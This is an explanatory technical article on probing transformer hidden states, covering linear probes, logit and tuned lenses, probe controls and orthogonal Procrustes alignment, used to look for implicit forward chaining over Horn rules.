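# Linear probing of transformer layers with Procrustes alignment, and what it shows about learned algorithms such as forward chaining

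## Rule-based deduction and the hidden states of a transformer

Large language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. When asked whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules, a transformer can write out its reasoning before answering or answer immediately. If it answers immediately, there is no reasoning to read, but it may still have worked out intermediate conclusions. These would be in the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

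In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) looked for signs of forward chaining, a procedure that derives new facts from old ones round by round. They developed a method that rotates or reflects the hidden states from each layer to match those of the last layer as closely as possible, which is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It then reads the result with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. They found what looked like traces of forward chaining. Judging that finding requires knowing what forward chaining does and how much of it a transformer can carry out.

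### Facts, rules and forward chaining

The logic is deliberately small. Its units are propositions, which are statements such as "Alice is happy" and can be written as single letters. A fact is a proposition given as true. A Horn rule, such as "if A and B, then C", has one or more premises joined by "and", a single conclusion, and no negation. (Logicians use "Horn clause" for a slightly wider class and call this form a definite clause.) The query is the proposition being asked about.

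A proposition is provable if it is a given fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable. Every derivation must trace back to facts, so the rules "P to Q" and "Q to P" alone prove neither P nor Q. An unprovable proposition is one that does not follow from the given facts and rules, which does not make it false.

A problem might have one fact, A, and four rules: A implies B, B implies C, A and C together imply D, and E implies F. Forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are already known, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

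| Round | Rule that adds something | Known facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A |
| 1 | A to B | A, B |
| 2 | B to C | A, B, C |
| 3 | A and C to D | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | none | A, B, C, D |

The query D is provable, but F is not, because E is neither given nor derived. Every round except the last must add at least one proposition, so the procedure always stops. It also derives all the logical consequences of a set of rules, which is how Poole and Mackworth present it in the textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses*.

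Backward chaining starts from the query, looks for rules that conclude it, and turns their premises into new queries until it reaches facts or runs out of rules. To prove D, it would go to A and C, from C to B, and from B to the fact A. To prove F, it would go to E and fail there.

The number of rounds is a measure of difficulty. $K_0$ is the set of given facts, and $K_{t+1}$ is $K_t$ together with the conclusion of every rule whose premises all lie in $K_t$. The logical depth δ of a provable query is the smallest $t$ for which $K_t$ contains it, so D has depth 3. For an unprovable query, Vompa and Tammet use the round at which nothing new can be derived, the smallest $t$ with $K_{t+1} = K_t$. F therefore also has depth 3, although it is only one rule away from a dead end.

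*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the source of Vompa and Tammet's problem format, instead measured the depth of an unprovable query by how deep its possible proofs go before they fail. This backward-chaining measure would make F shallow. But when Vompa and Tammet balanced randomly generated problems by backward depth, the unprovable ones clustered at low forward depths, so a network could use depth as a hint about the answer without deducing anything. Counting forward rounds for both provable and unprovable queries removes that hint.

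### What a transformer computes

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of one, but in Vompa and Tammet's logic problems each mention of a proposition is a token. If the query is D, the small problem above has twelve tokens: one for the fact, nine for the rules, one for a marker before the query, and one for D. The proposition C appears twice, as the conclusion of one rule and as a premise of another.

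For every token the network holds a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, set out the arithmetic compactly. The vector starts as the sum of a part that encodes which token this is and a part that encodes its position. Each layer then computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + u_i^{(\ell)}$$

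The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer adds can remain for a later layer to use or cancel out.

In the standard design, the update comes from attention and a feedforward step. Attention moves information between tokens. It compares a vector computed from one token with vectors computed from the others, converts the matches into weights, and brings in a weighted average of information from the matching tokens. The feedforward step then processes each token separately, so it can combine what attention has brought in but cannot get information directly from other tokens.

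After the last layer the network has to turn a hidden state into an answer. It rescales the hidden state of the final token to a standard size and multiplies it with one learned vector per possible output. These vectors are the output weights. For a question of provability only two of them matter, $w_p$ for "provable" and $w_u$ for "unprovable", and with $\hat h$ for the rescaled hidden state the probability of the answer "provable" is

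$$p = \frac{e^{\hat h \cdot w_p}}{e^{\hat h \cdot w_p} + e^{\hat h \cdot w_u}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\hat h \cdot (w_p - w_u)}}$$

So the answer depends only on how far the rescaled final hidden state lies along a single direction, $w_p - w_u$. What the earlier layers compute affects the answer only if it moves the state along that direction.

### How many steps fit into one pass

A forward pass runs the input through all L layers once. Each layer can do many computations in parallel across all tokens. But each layer works from the hidden states the previous layer produced, and no layer receives results from later ones, so a step that needs another step's result generally has to happen in a later layer.

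Forward chaining fits this arrangement rather well, one round to a layer. Zhang and colleagues proved as much by building such a network by hand. They used the design of BERT, an early transformer language model, and chose all the weights themselves. The first layer gathers each rule into a single vector with four segments, three for premises and one for the conclusion, and each segment ends in a number that records whether its proposition has been proved. (Rules with fewer premises get dummy ones that are always true.) In every later layer, attention lets each premise look for a conclusion that names the same proposition and copy its truth value, which arrives as something between 0.8 and 1 if proved and between 0 and 0.2 if not. The feedforward step adds up the three premise values to a sum $s$ and computes

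$$10\,[\max(0, s-2.3) - \max(0, s-2.4)]$$

If all three premises are proved, the sum is at least 2.4 and the formula returns 1. If any premise is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula returns 0. The formula therefore computes a logical "and", and its result becomes the new truth value of the conclusion. On the small problem, B, C and D would switch from 0 to 1 in three successive layers. Zhang and colleagues showed that n layers built this way solve every problem in their format that needs up to n − 2 steps.

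One round of deduction per layer is natural, but a network could also use fewer layers by combining rules into longer ones before applying them to any facts (rule synthesis). For chains of single-premise rules, this can cut the number of layers to roughly the logarithm of the chain's length. In a related result that illustrates the saving, Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for graphs of up to 2.1 billion.

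Rules with several premises are harder to compress. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, roughly the class that constant-depth circuits can handle at any input length. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, general deduction with Horn rules lies outside TC⁰. Such a transformer therefore cannot solve every Horn deduction problem as the problems grow, though it may solve all the small ones, which are the ones experimenters test.

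Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated the limit for real models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They broke the computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and counted the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the chain between one token of text and the next has at most 4,490 operations, and the length of the input accounts for only 120 of them. Most of the operations in the chain add up the products inside matrix multiplications, so there is not room for thousands of deductions. Using a similar measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth in open models correlates closely with the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. The main way around the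 limit is to change the design. For instance, a looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, and each loop adds to the depth.

The other way around the limit on depth is to write down intermediate steps. In direct mode, the model answers after a single pass. In chain-of-thought mode, it first writes its reasoning as text, and each token it writes becomes new input to the first layer. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, this text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. A model in chain-of-thought mode could write B, then C, then D, using all its layers for each. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves a large theoretical gain for a graph-connectivity problem. A transformer of bounded depth can solve the problem if its chain of thought may grow with the graph, but chains of constant length leave it inside TC⁰.

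The gap also appears in practice. Vompa and Tammet gave their logic problems to open models of around 30 billion parameters, which are well short of frontier models. On one set of problems, accuracy in direct mode fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, from depth 2 onwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% with written reasoning. Small networks that they trained specifically on such problems did far better in direct mode, which makes their inner workings worth examining.

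### Where an intermediate conclusion would have to be

A high score in direct mode does not show how the network reached its answers. Zhang and colleagues built a BERT that performs forward chaining, and also trained one in the ordinary way on problems with randomly drawn rules. The trained network was right 95.5% of the time at depth 6 on new problems of the same kind. They then tested it on problems made in the opposite order, with the truth values fixed first and the rules drawn to fit, and accuracy at depth 6 fell to 57.3%. Both sets follow the same logic, so the network had not learned a general procedure for deduction. Part of the explanation was that it had learned to use the number of rules as a cue, because a query is more likely to be provable when a problem has more rules. When they rebalanced the training data to remove that cue, accuracy on the second set rose from 57.3% to 68.1%,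 but they argue that there are far too many such cues to remove them all.

Hidden states are of interest because each layer works only from the hidden states left by the layer before it. If a network derives D in layer 3 by checking that A and C both hold, the information that C holds must already be in the hidden states after layer 2, at one or more of the twelve tokens. It might be at the C that ends the rule "B to C", at the C among the premises of the next rule, or spread over several tokens.

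In the network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, a specific, known number represents each conclusion. A trained network can instead store "C is provable" as any pattern across hundreds of numbers, and the pattern may differ from layer to layer. It also may not represent every intermediate conclusion. For example, a network that first merged "A to B" and "B to C" into "A to C" could prove C, and then D, without representing that B holds.

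A researcher looking for a conclusion such as C in the hidden states doesn't know beforehand where it is or what form it takes. It is even harder to say what finding C would prove. The facts and rules already settle whether C is provable, so a powerful enough decoder could work it out from the input without using anything the network computed. And even if the network did compute C, its answer about D might depend on something else, such as the number of rules.

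## Reading a conclusion out of an intermediate layer

A researcher who wants to know whether a network has derived C needs a readout, a function that takes a hidden state and returns a label such as "provable" or "unprovable". The two common ways to get one are training a small classifier for each layer on examples with known answers, and applying the weights that produce the network's final answer at an earlier layer.

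### Training a new probe at each layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool for looking inside deep networks. For a hidden state $h$ of $d$ numbers and a property with $k$ possible values, the probe computes

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The weights $W$ are a $k \times d$ matrix, and the bias $b$ is a list of $k$ numbers. The probe uses them to compute a score for each possible value, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property such as "C is provable", only one direction matters, as in the network's own final answer. The probe predicts "provable" whenever $w \cdot h + \beta$ is positive, where $w$ is the difference between the two rows of $W$ and $\beta$ is the difference between the two biases.

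To train such a probe, a researcher runs the network on several thousand logic problems and saves one hidden state from each, such as the state at the C in the rule "B to C" after layer 2. An ordinary forward-chaining program supplies the labels. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q$ for the correct label. The network's weights stay frozen, so training the probe cannot change the network, and Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on new problems.

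That accuracy measures linear separability, or how well a flat boundary divides the "provable" states from the "unprovable" ones, rather than the amount of information in them. Each layer works only from the one before, so the hidden states taken together can't contain more information about the input than they did a layer earlier, although a single token's state can gain information through attention. But the information can become easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same picture printed as raw computer code. The code contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

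Vompa and Tammet argue that a network that really chains rules has to check whether each rule's premises hold, so the truth values of those premises must be linearly accessible. This is plausible, since attention and the feedforward step both start by multiplying the rescaled hidden state by a matrix. But the argument isn't conclusive, because a feedforward step could do some nonlinear decoding before it combines the premises.

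A low probe score is hard to interpret. Suppose a network recorded "C is provable" by giving two of its numbers the same sign and "C is unprovable" by giving them opposite signs. The information would be complete, but no flat boundary would separate the two cases, so a linear probe would do no better than guessing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable from the activations the researcher probed.

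### Applying the network's own output weights early

A transformer's last step is already a linear probe on the final layer, with weights that the network learned in its own training. In 2020 a researcher writing under the name nostalgebraist applied these weights to the earlier layers of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. This readout, the logit lens, is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})$$

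where $W_U$ is the table of output weights and "norm" the usual rescaling. Softmax then gives probabilities, as at the last layer. The researcher fits nothing and needs no labels.

The logit lens makes some sense because each layer adds to the hidden state, so reading an intermediate layer only leaves out the later layers' updates. On GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that it works less well on some other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often just the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some outputs over others, and at most layers its average prediction differed from the model's average final output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, two fully trained Pythia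 models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. Later layers may add updates that are far from zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the result. Layers may also arrange the same information differently. Their tuned lens corrects for both by passing the hidden state through a fitted affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift:

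$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens fits a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer and leaves $W_U$ unchanged. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the network's final output distribution and the lens's. A probe trained on correct answers can score better by working out things that the network never does, but the tuned lens improves only by matching the network's output, right or wrong. On the models tested, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

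It also has many more parameters than a probe for a yes-or-no question. At a width of 256, the size of Vompa and Tammet's main networks, a tuned lens fits 65,792 numbers per layer and a two-class linear probe fits 514. (For language models the comparison usually goes the other way, because a new probe over the whole vocabulary would need a row for each of tens of thousands of outputs.)

The tuned lens has a more serious weakness for finding intermediate steps, which is that it is trained to predict the network's final answer as early as possible from whatever information is available. If the query is D and the network has so far derived only B, nothing in this training requires the fitted map to preserve B. The map may instead use a cue, such as the number of rules, that happens to predict the network's eventual answer about D. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,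 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, warns that the fitted maps may obscure intermediate steps and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over them more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens, a newer readout that the survey credits to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), is meant to avoid this by replacing the fitted map with a matrix of average derivatives. These measure how much a small change in a hidden state at one layer changes the final hidden states, at the same token and later ones. Applying the output weights then shows which outputs the current state would tend to promote at any later point in the text. Barez and colleagues report that the lens has helped with multi-step reasoning tasks. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, and noisy before that.

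All these lenses can express only what the output weights can. This limits their use in a logic problem, where the network might store C's status along a direction unrelated to the final answer. A labelled probe could still detect that information, but a lens would not.

### Why a probe can fail one layer later

It may seem odd that a probe should need any adjustment between layers, given that each layer only adds to the hidden state. The score of a fixed probe changes from one layer to the next by

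$$w \cdot h^{(\ell+1)} - w \cdot h^{(\ell)} = w \cdot u^{(\ell+1)}$$

If the update $u$ has no component along $w$, the old probe still works. If the update adds the same amount along $w$ in every problem, the probe ranks the states in the same order, but its threshold is wrong and it might classify everything as provable. The update can also remove the information from one direction and write it along another.

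An example with a two-dimensional hidden state shows that a probe fitted to one layer can fail completely at the next. After layer 2, the state is (1, 0) if C is provable and (−1, 0) if it is not, so a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ is always right. Layer 3 adds (−1, 1) in the first case and (1, −1) in the second, which gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now returns zero for both. Layer 3 has rotated the states by 90 degrees and kept them the same distance apart, so a probe with $w = (0, 1)$ would always be right.

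The same holds in any number of dimensions. If a rotation $R$ turns every hidden state $h$ into $Rh$, then turning the probe in the same way restores its scores exactly, because rotations leave dot products unchanged:

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

Real layers do more than rotate hidden states; they can also shift and stretch them, according to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance, which describes how the numbers in a hidden state vary together, and found that it differed more between layers that were further apart. One early layer also introduced two dimensions with values so large that they dominated all the others.

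Vompa and Tammet cite this work for the claim that a probe trained at one layer often fails at the next, which is their reason for aligning the layers. The effect measured in the work is milder. When Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens to a layer other than its own, the loss in accuracy was usually modest for nearby layers and grew as the covariances diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78). So in a model with dozens of layers, the failure is gradual. An eight-layer network such as Vompa and Tammet's may well change more at each step. In their networks, the raw hidden states become less similar from layer to layer to the vectors that mark a token as a fact, premise or conclusion.

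Training a new probe at every layer avoids the problem of drift, but it makes the layers harder to compare because each probe can learn a different direction. The probe at layer 2 might respond to a cue that correlates with C's provability and the probe at layer 5 to the provability itself, yet both scores would be plotted on the same curve. Vompa and Tammet instead use the output weights for every layer, and use Procrustes alignment to rotate each layer's hidden states to fit them.

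### High scores for the wrong reasons

A probe trained on labels can learn the task itself, so its accuracy may partly reflect that learning rather than what the layer encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate this effect. They probed ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, then every "dog" counted as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Memorisation still works on new sentences because the same words recur. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

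| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer, gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so its extra power went almost entirely into memorising. Plotting accuracy against depth can also mislead. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy but layer 2 has the higher selectivity, possibly because words are easier to identify from layer 1.

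Some researchers question control tasks as a test of probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied one to a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that random labels may still be recoverable from the hidden states. Each random tag depends on the word, and hidden states usually carry the word's identity. If so, a high control score partly reflects the hidden states and not only the probe.

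For logic problems, the equivalent control would give each of the 150 propositions in Vompa and Tammet's vocabulary a fixed random label. This would measure the probe's capacity, but there is little risk of it memorising propositions, since the same proposition can be provable in one problem and unprovable in the next. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has a control better suited to computations that unfold in steps. It probes small networks for a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and the control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the odd-or-even task, control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%, a gap that memorising cannot explain.

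A probe can fit its training data well but fail on new data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes on language models. On their training data, 591 of these probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time. On new data, 426 of those 591 did so less than 50% of the time.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. In Vompa and Tammet's randomly generated problems, before they balanced the data, the number of rules that conclude the query correlated at 0.486 with whether the query was provable. If a hidden state encoded only this count, a probe for provability would still score well above chance, even if the model had done no deduction. A control with shuffled labels doesn't detect this problem, because shuffling also breaks the labels' correlation with the count.

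One remedy is to shuffle labels within narrower groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would work when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states from the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes still scored an average of 0.284 higher than the control on AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With logic problems, a researcher could likewise shuffle labels only among problems with the same number of rules.

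Another remedy is to train a classifier on the raw input, without the network, and measure its accuracy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with short strings of letters from the text. *Excess Separability* recommends using the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two groups. For logic problems, this baseline needs a limit because the raw input already determines the answer. The classifier could sensibly be restricted to counts of facts, rules and mentions of the proposition, which require no chaining.

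The third source of misleading scores is the architecture. A network with random weights still mixes its input in complicated ways, some of which are useful to a probe. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), A S, Ranasinghe and Tam could read many chemical properties from a network that designs molecules, but they could read them about equally well from an untrained copy. Even for drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other.

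*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher gives the network random weights many times, trains a probe on each version, and counts how often a random version does at least as well as the trained one. In one experiment, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and is preserved by random layers. Training therefore contributes the margin over the random network.

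The paper suggests that a property not linearly decodable from the tokens would make a useful contrast. The provability of a proposition several rules away from the facts looks like a good candidate, at least once surface cues are controlled for, because an untrained network is unlikely to carry out three rounds of forward chaining by accident.

These controls are not interchangeable. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used several to test whether a model's hidden states show which of an AI agent's actions depend on which earlier ones. An untrained copy of the model scored an AUROC of 0.755 and beat its random-label control by a clear margin (p < 0.005), so a network that had learned nothing would have passed on that control alone. But five simple position features scored 0.792 without any network, and adding the untrained network's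 hidden states to them lowered the score to 0.738.

Readouts that reuse the output weights need some of these controls more than others. The logit lens has no fitted parameters, so it cannot memorise labels. Surface cues can still affect it, as they can any method that applies the same weights after an alignment. A network that has learned to answer "provable" when there are many rules may push its hidden states towards that answer in the first layer or two. The lens would then correctly show that the hidden states favour "provable", well before any chain of deductions could have reached the query.

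## Orthogonal Procrustes alignment between layers

Vompa and Tammet apply to each layer the rotation or reflection that brings its hidden states as close as possible to those of the last layer. Finding this transformation is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it doesn't require iterative training as the tuned lens does. It also doesn't require labels for which propositions are provable.

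### The problem and its solution

A researcher runs the network on some problems and saves the hidden states of the same $n$ tokens at two layers. The matrix $H$ has one row per token and holds the states after layer $\ell$. The matrix $H^*$ holds the states of the same tokens, in the same order, at the target layer. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $R$ that achieves

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \|HR - H^*\|_F^2$$

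The condition $R^\top R = I$ makes $R$ orthogonal, which means that it can only rotate or reflect. The squared Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the expression measures the total squared distance between the turned states and their targets. (Procrustes was a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit a bed. The orthogonal version of the problem allows neither.)

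Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, and Weisstein, in *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, gives a short derivation. It starts by expanding the square:

$$\|HR - H^*\|_F^2 = \|HR\|_F^2 + \|H^*\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top H^\top H^*)$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying by the orthogonal matrix $R$ leaves the length of every row of $H$ unchanged, so $\|HR\|_F^2$ equals $\|H\|_F^2$. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the distance is smallest when the trace is largest.

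The matrix $H^\top H^*$ records which coordinates at layer $\ell$ go with which coordinates at the target. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies each token's $i$-th number at layer $\ell$ by its $j$-th number at the target, and adds up the products. Like any matrix, it has a singular value decomposition,

$$H^\top H^* = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ that are never negative. These entries are the singular values. The trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so

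$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U\Sigma V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma) = \sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U$$

As a product of orthogonal matrices, $Z$ is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots$, and it reaches that value when $Z$ is the identity matrix. Solving $V^\top R^\top U = I$ for $R$ gives

$$R = UV^\top$$

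The remaining squared distance is $\|H\|_F^2 + \|H^*\|_F^2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i$. If no singular value is zero, this $R$ is the only solution. Otherwise, several matrices may do equally well.

Wang and Mahadevan (2008), in *Manifold Alignment using Procrustes Analysis*, used this solution to align whole data sets when only some of their members have known counterparts. In one example, they aligned two three-dimensional models of the same protein, a chain of 215 amino acids. They enlarged one model by a factor of four, fitted the alignment on 54 of the amino acids, and applied it to the entire chain, after which the two shapes matched very well. Vompa and Tammet, who cite this work, likewise fit $R$ on a sample of their training problems and apply it to hidden states from other problems. Between layers, the counterparts are all known, because each token at one layer corresponds to itself at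 another.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose two tokens have the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) after layer $\ell$, and the states (0, 2) and (−1, 0) at the target layer. Then

$$H^\top H^* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

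The last expression is the decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, with singular values 4 and 1. Multiplying $U$ by $V^\top$ gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a quarter turn. It takes (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so both tokens land exactly on their targets. The formula for the remaining distance agrees: 5 + 5 − 2(4 + 1) = 0.

Adding a third token, with state (1, 0) and target (0, −1), lowers the 4 in $H^\top H^*$ to 3. The singular values are now 3 and 1, but $R$ stays the same. The quarter turn takes the new token to (0, 1), opposite its target, which leaves a residual of (0, −2) with squared length 4.

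That residual is a real change of state. The first and third tokens point the same way at layer $\ell$ but in opposite directions at the target layer, and no rotation could cause that. If "up" meant provable at the target layer, something between the two layers would have distinguished the third token from the first. Vompa and Tammet want to separate such changes from rotations. They compare the network's work to solving a Rubik's cube, where a player turns the whole cube for a better view and twists its faces to make progress. Alignment should remove the rotations, which correspond to turning the whole cube, and leave the changes of state, which correspond to the twists.

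The fit separates a change in state from the general turn only if most tokens keep their state. With five copies of the third token instead of one, the 4 in $H^\top H^*$ becomes −1, and the best $R$ is a reflection that takes (1, 0) to (0, −1). All five copies then fit exactly, and the residual moves to the first token, which fitted before. With four copies, the entry is zero and the two solutions tie. So if a layer changed the state of most tokens in the same way, the fit would count the change as part of the general turn. Each token's weight is the length of its state at layer $\ell$ times the length at the target, so it takes more than four tokens of length 1 to outweigh one of length 2.

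### What an orthogonal map keeps and what it forbids

Applying the same orthogonal map to the hidden states and the probe leaves the probe's scores unchanged, because orthogonal maps preserve dot products. They also preserve lengths, angles and distances, so the gap between "provable" and "unprovable" states stays the same size. Other invertible linear maps preserve separability too, but they can change the size of the gap.

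An unrestricted linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. It can even merge states that differ in only one coordinate by setting that coordinate to zero. Suppose the states for "C is provable" and "C is unprovable" differ only by 0.01 in one coordinate. A linear map could multiply that coordinate by 100, and the output weights might then give a confident answer. After a rotation, the distance between the states would still be 0.01. Orthogonally aligned states therefore give a clear answer only if the difference between them was already large relative to their size.

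| Map | Form | Free parameters | At $d = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $hR$, with $R^\top R = I$ | $d(d-1)/2$ | 32,640 |
| Linear | $hA$ | $d^2$ | 65,536 |
| Affine | $hA + b$ | $d^2 + d$ | 65,792 |

A 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix has 65,536 entries, but each column must have length 1, and each of the 32,640 pairs of columns must be perpendicular. This leaves 32,640 free parameters, about half as many as an unconstrained linear map has.

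The orthogonal fit is stricter than the count suggests. A linear map can send 256 linearly independent states to any targets, even random ones, with no error. An orthogonal map can do so only if the lengths of the states and the angles between them match those of the targets.

The third token from the example shows how the extra freedom affects the fit when a state really changes. The best linear map sends (2, 0) to (0, 1.2) and (1, 0) to (0, 0.6). Shrinking both states lowers the total squared error from 4 to 3.2, but the first token now misses its target too, although nothing unusual happened to it.

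An alignment with lower error can be less useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared rotations and affine maps between language models trained separately on different languages. The mean squared error was 2.258 with no map, 0.689 with a rotation and 0.439 with an affine map. But the rotation was better than the affine map at retrieval, or finding an item's counterpart in the other model. It ranked the right counterpart first 88.7% of the time, against 0.2% with no map. Affine maps reduce error partly by rescaling the axes, which distorts the angles between states. Aligning two layers of one network is a different case, but the trade-off is the same.

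### Centring, scaling and reflections

Researchers who use Procrustes alignment often subtract the average state from each matrix before the fit. *Rotate2Think* (2026), which applies the method to the hidden states of language models, does this and then adds the target's average back. In the row notation used here, a state $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h = (h - \mu)R + \mu^*$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are the average states at the two layers. The formula in Vompa and Tammet has no such step and fits $R$ to the hidden states as they are.

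Centring can matter when a layer shifts all states by the same amount. Take the states (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let a layer add (−1, 3) to both, giving (0, 4) and (0, 2). The layer hasn't rotated the difference between the two states, and a fit with centring preserves its direction. A fit without centring turns it by about 72 degrees, because matching the averages reduces the error more than matching the differences does. In 256 dimensions the effect is probably smaller, since the averages take up only one direction in each layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that later layers of language models can add updates whose average is far from zero, so the problem can arise in practice.

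Scaling is less of a problem. Wang and Mahadevan allow one overall scale factor $k$ along with the rotation. The best $R$ is the same with or without it, and the best factor is

$$k = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

In the protein example, the scale factor was 4.30, close to the fourfold enlargement. Hidden states need a similar correction if their absolute size matters. *StateBridge* (2026), a method for passing hidden states from one language model to another, adds a separate step to adjust their lengths, because final-layer states are much longer than input vectors and rotation doesn't change length. Vompa and Tammet don't need this step because their network rescales each state to a standard size before applying the output weights.

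A single scale factor does not correct for differences between directions, however. Squared distance gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most, which may not be the ones the network relies on. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only 8 of the 768 dimensions of a language model's states, chosen to retain 95% of the variance. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. A rotation could match 95% of the variation between two layers and still misplace the direction that holds a conclusion such as "C is provable".

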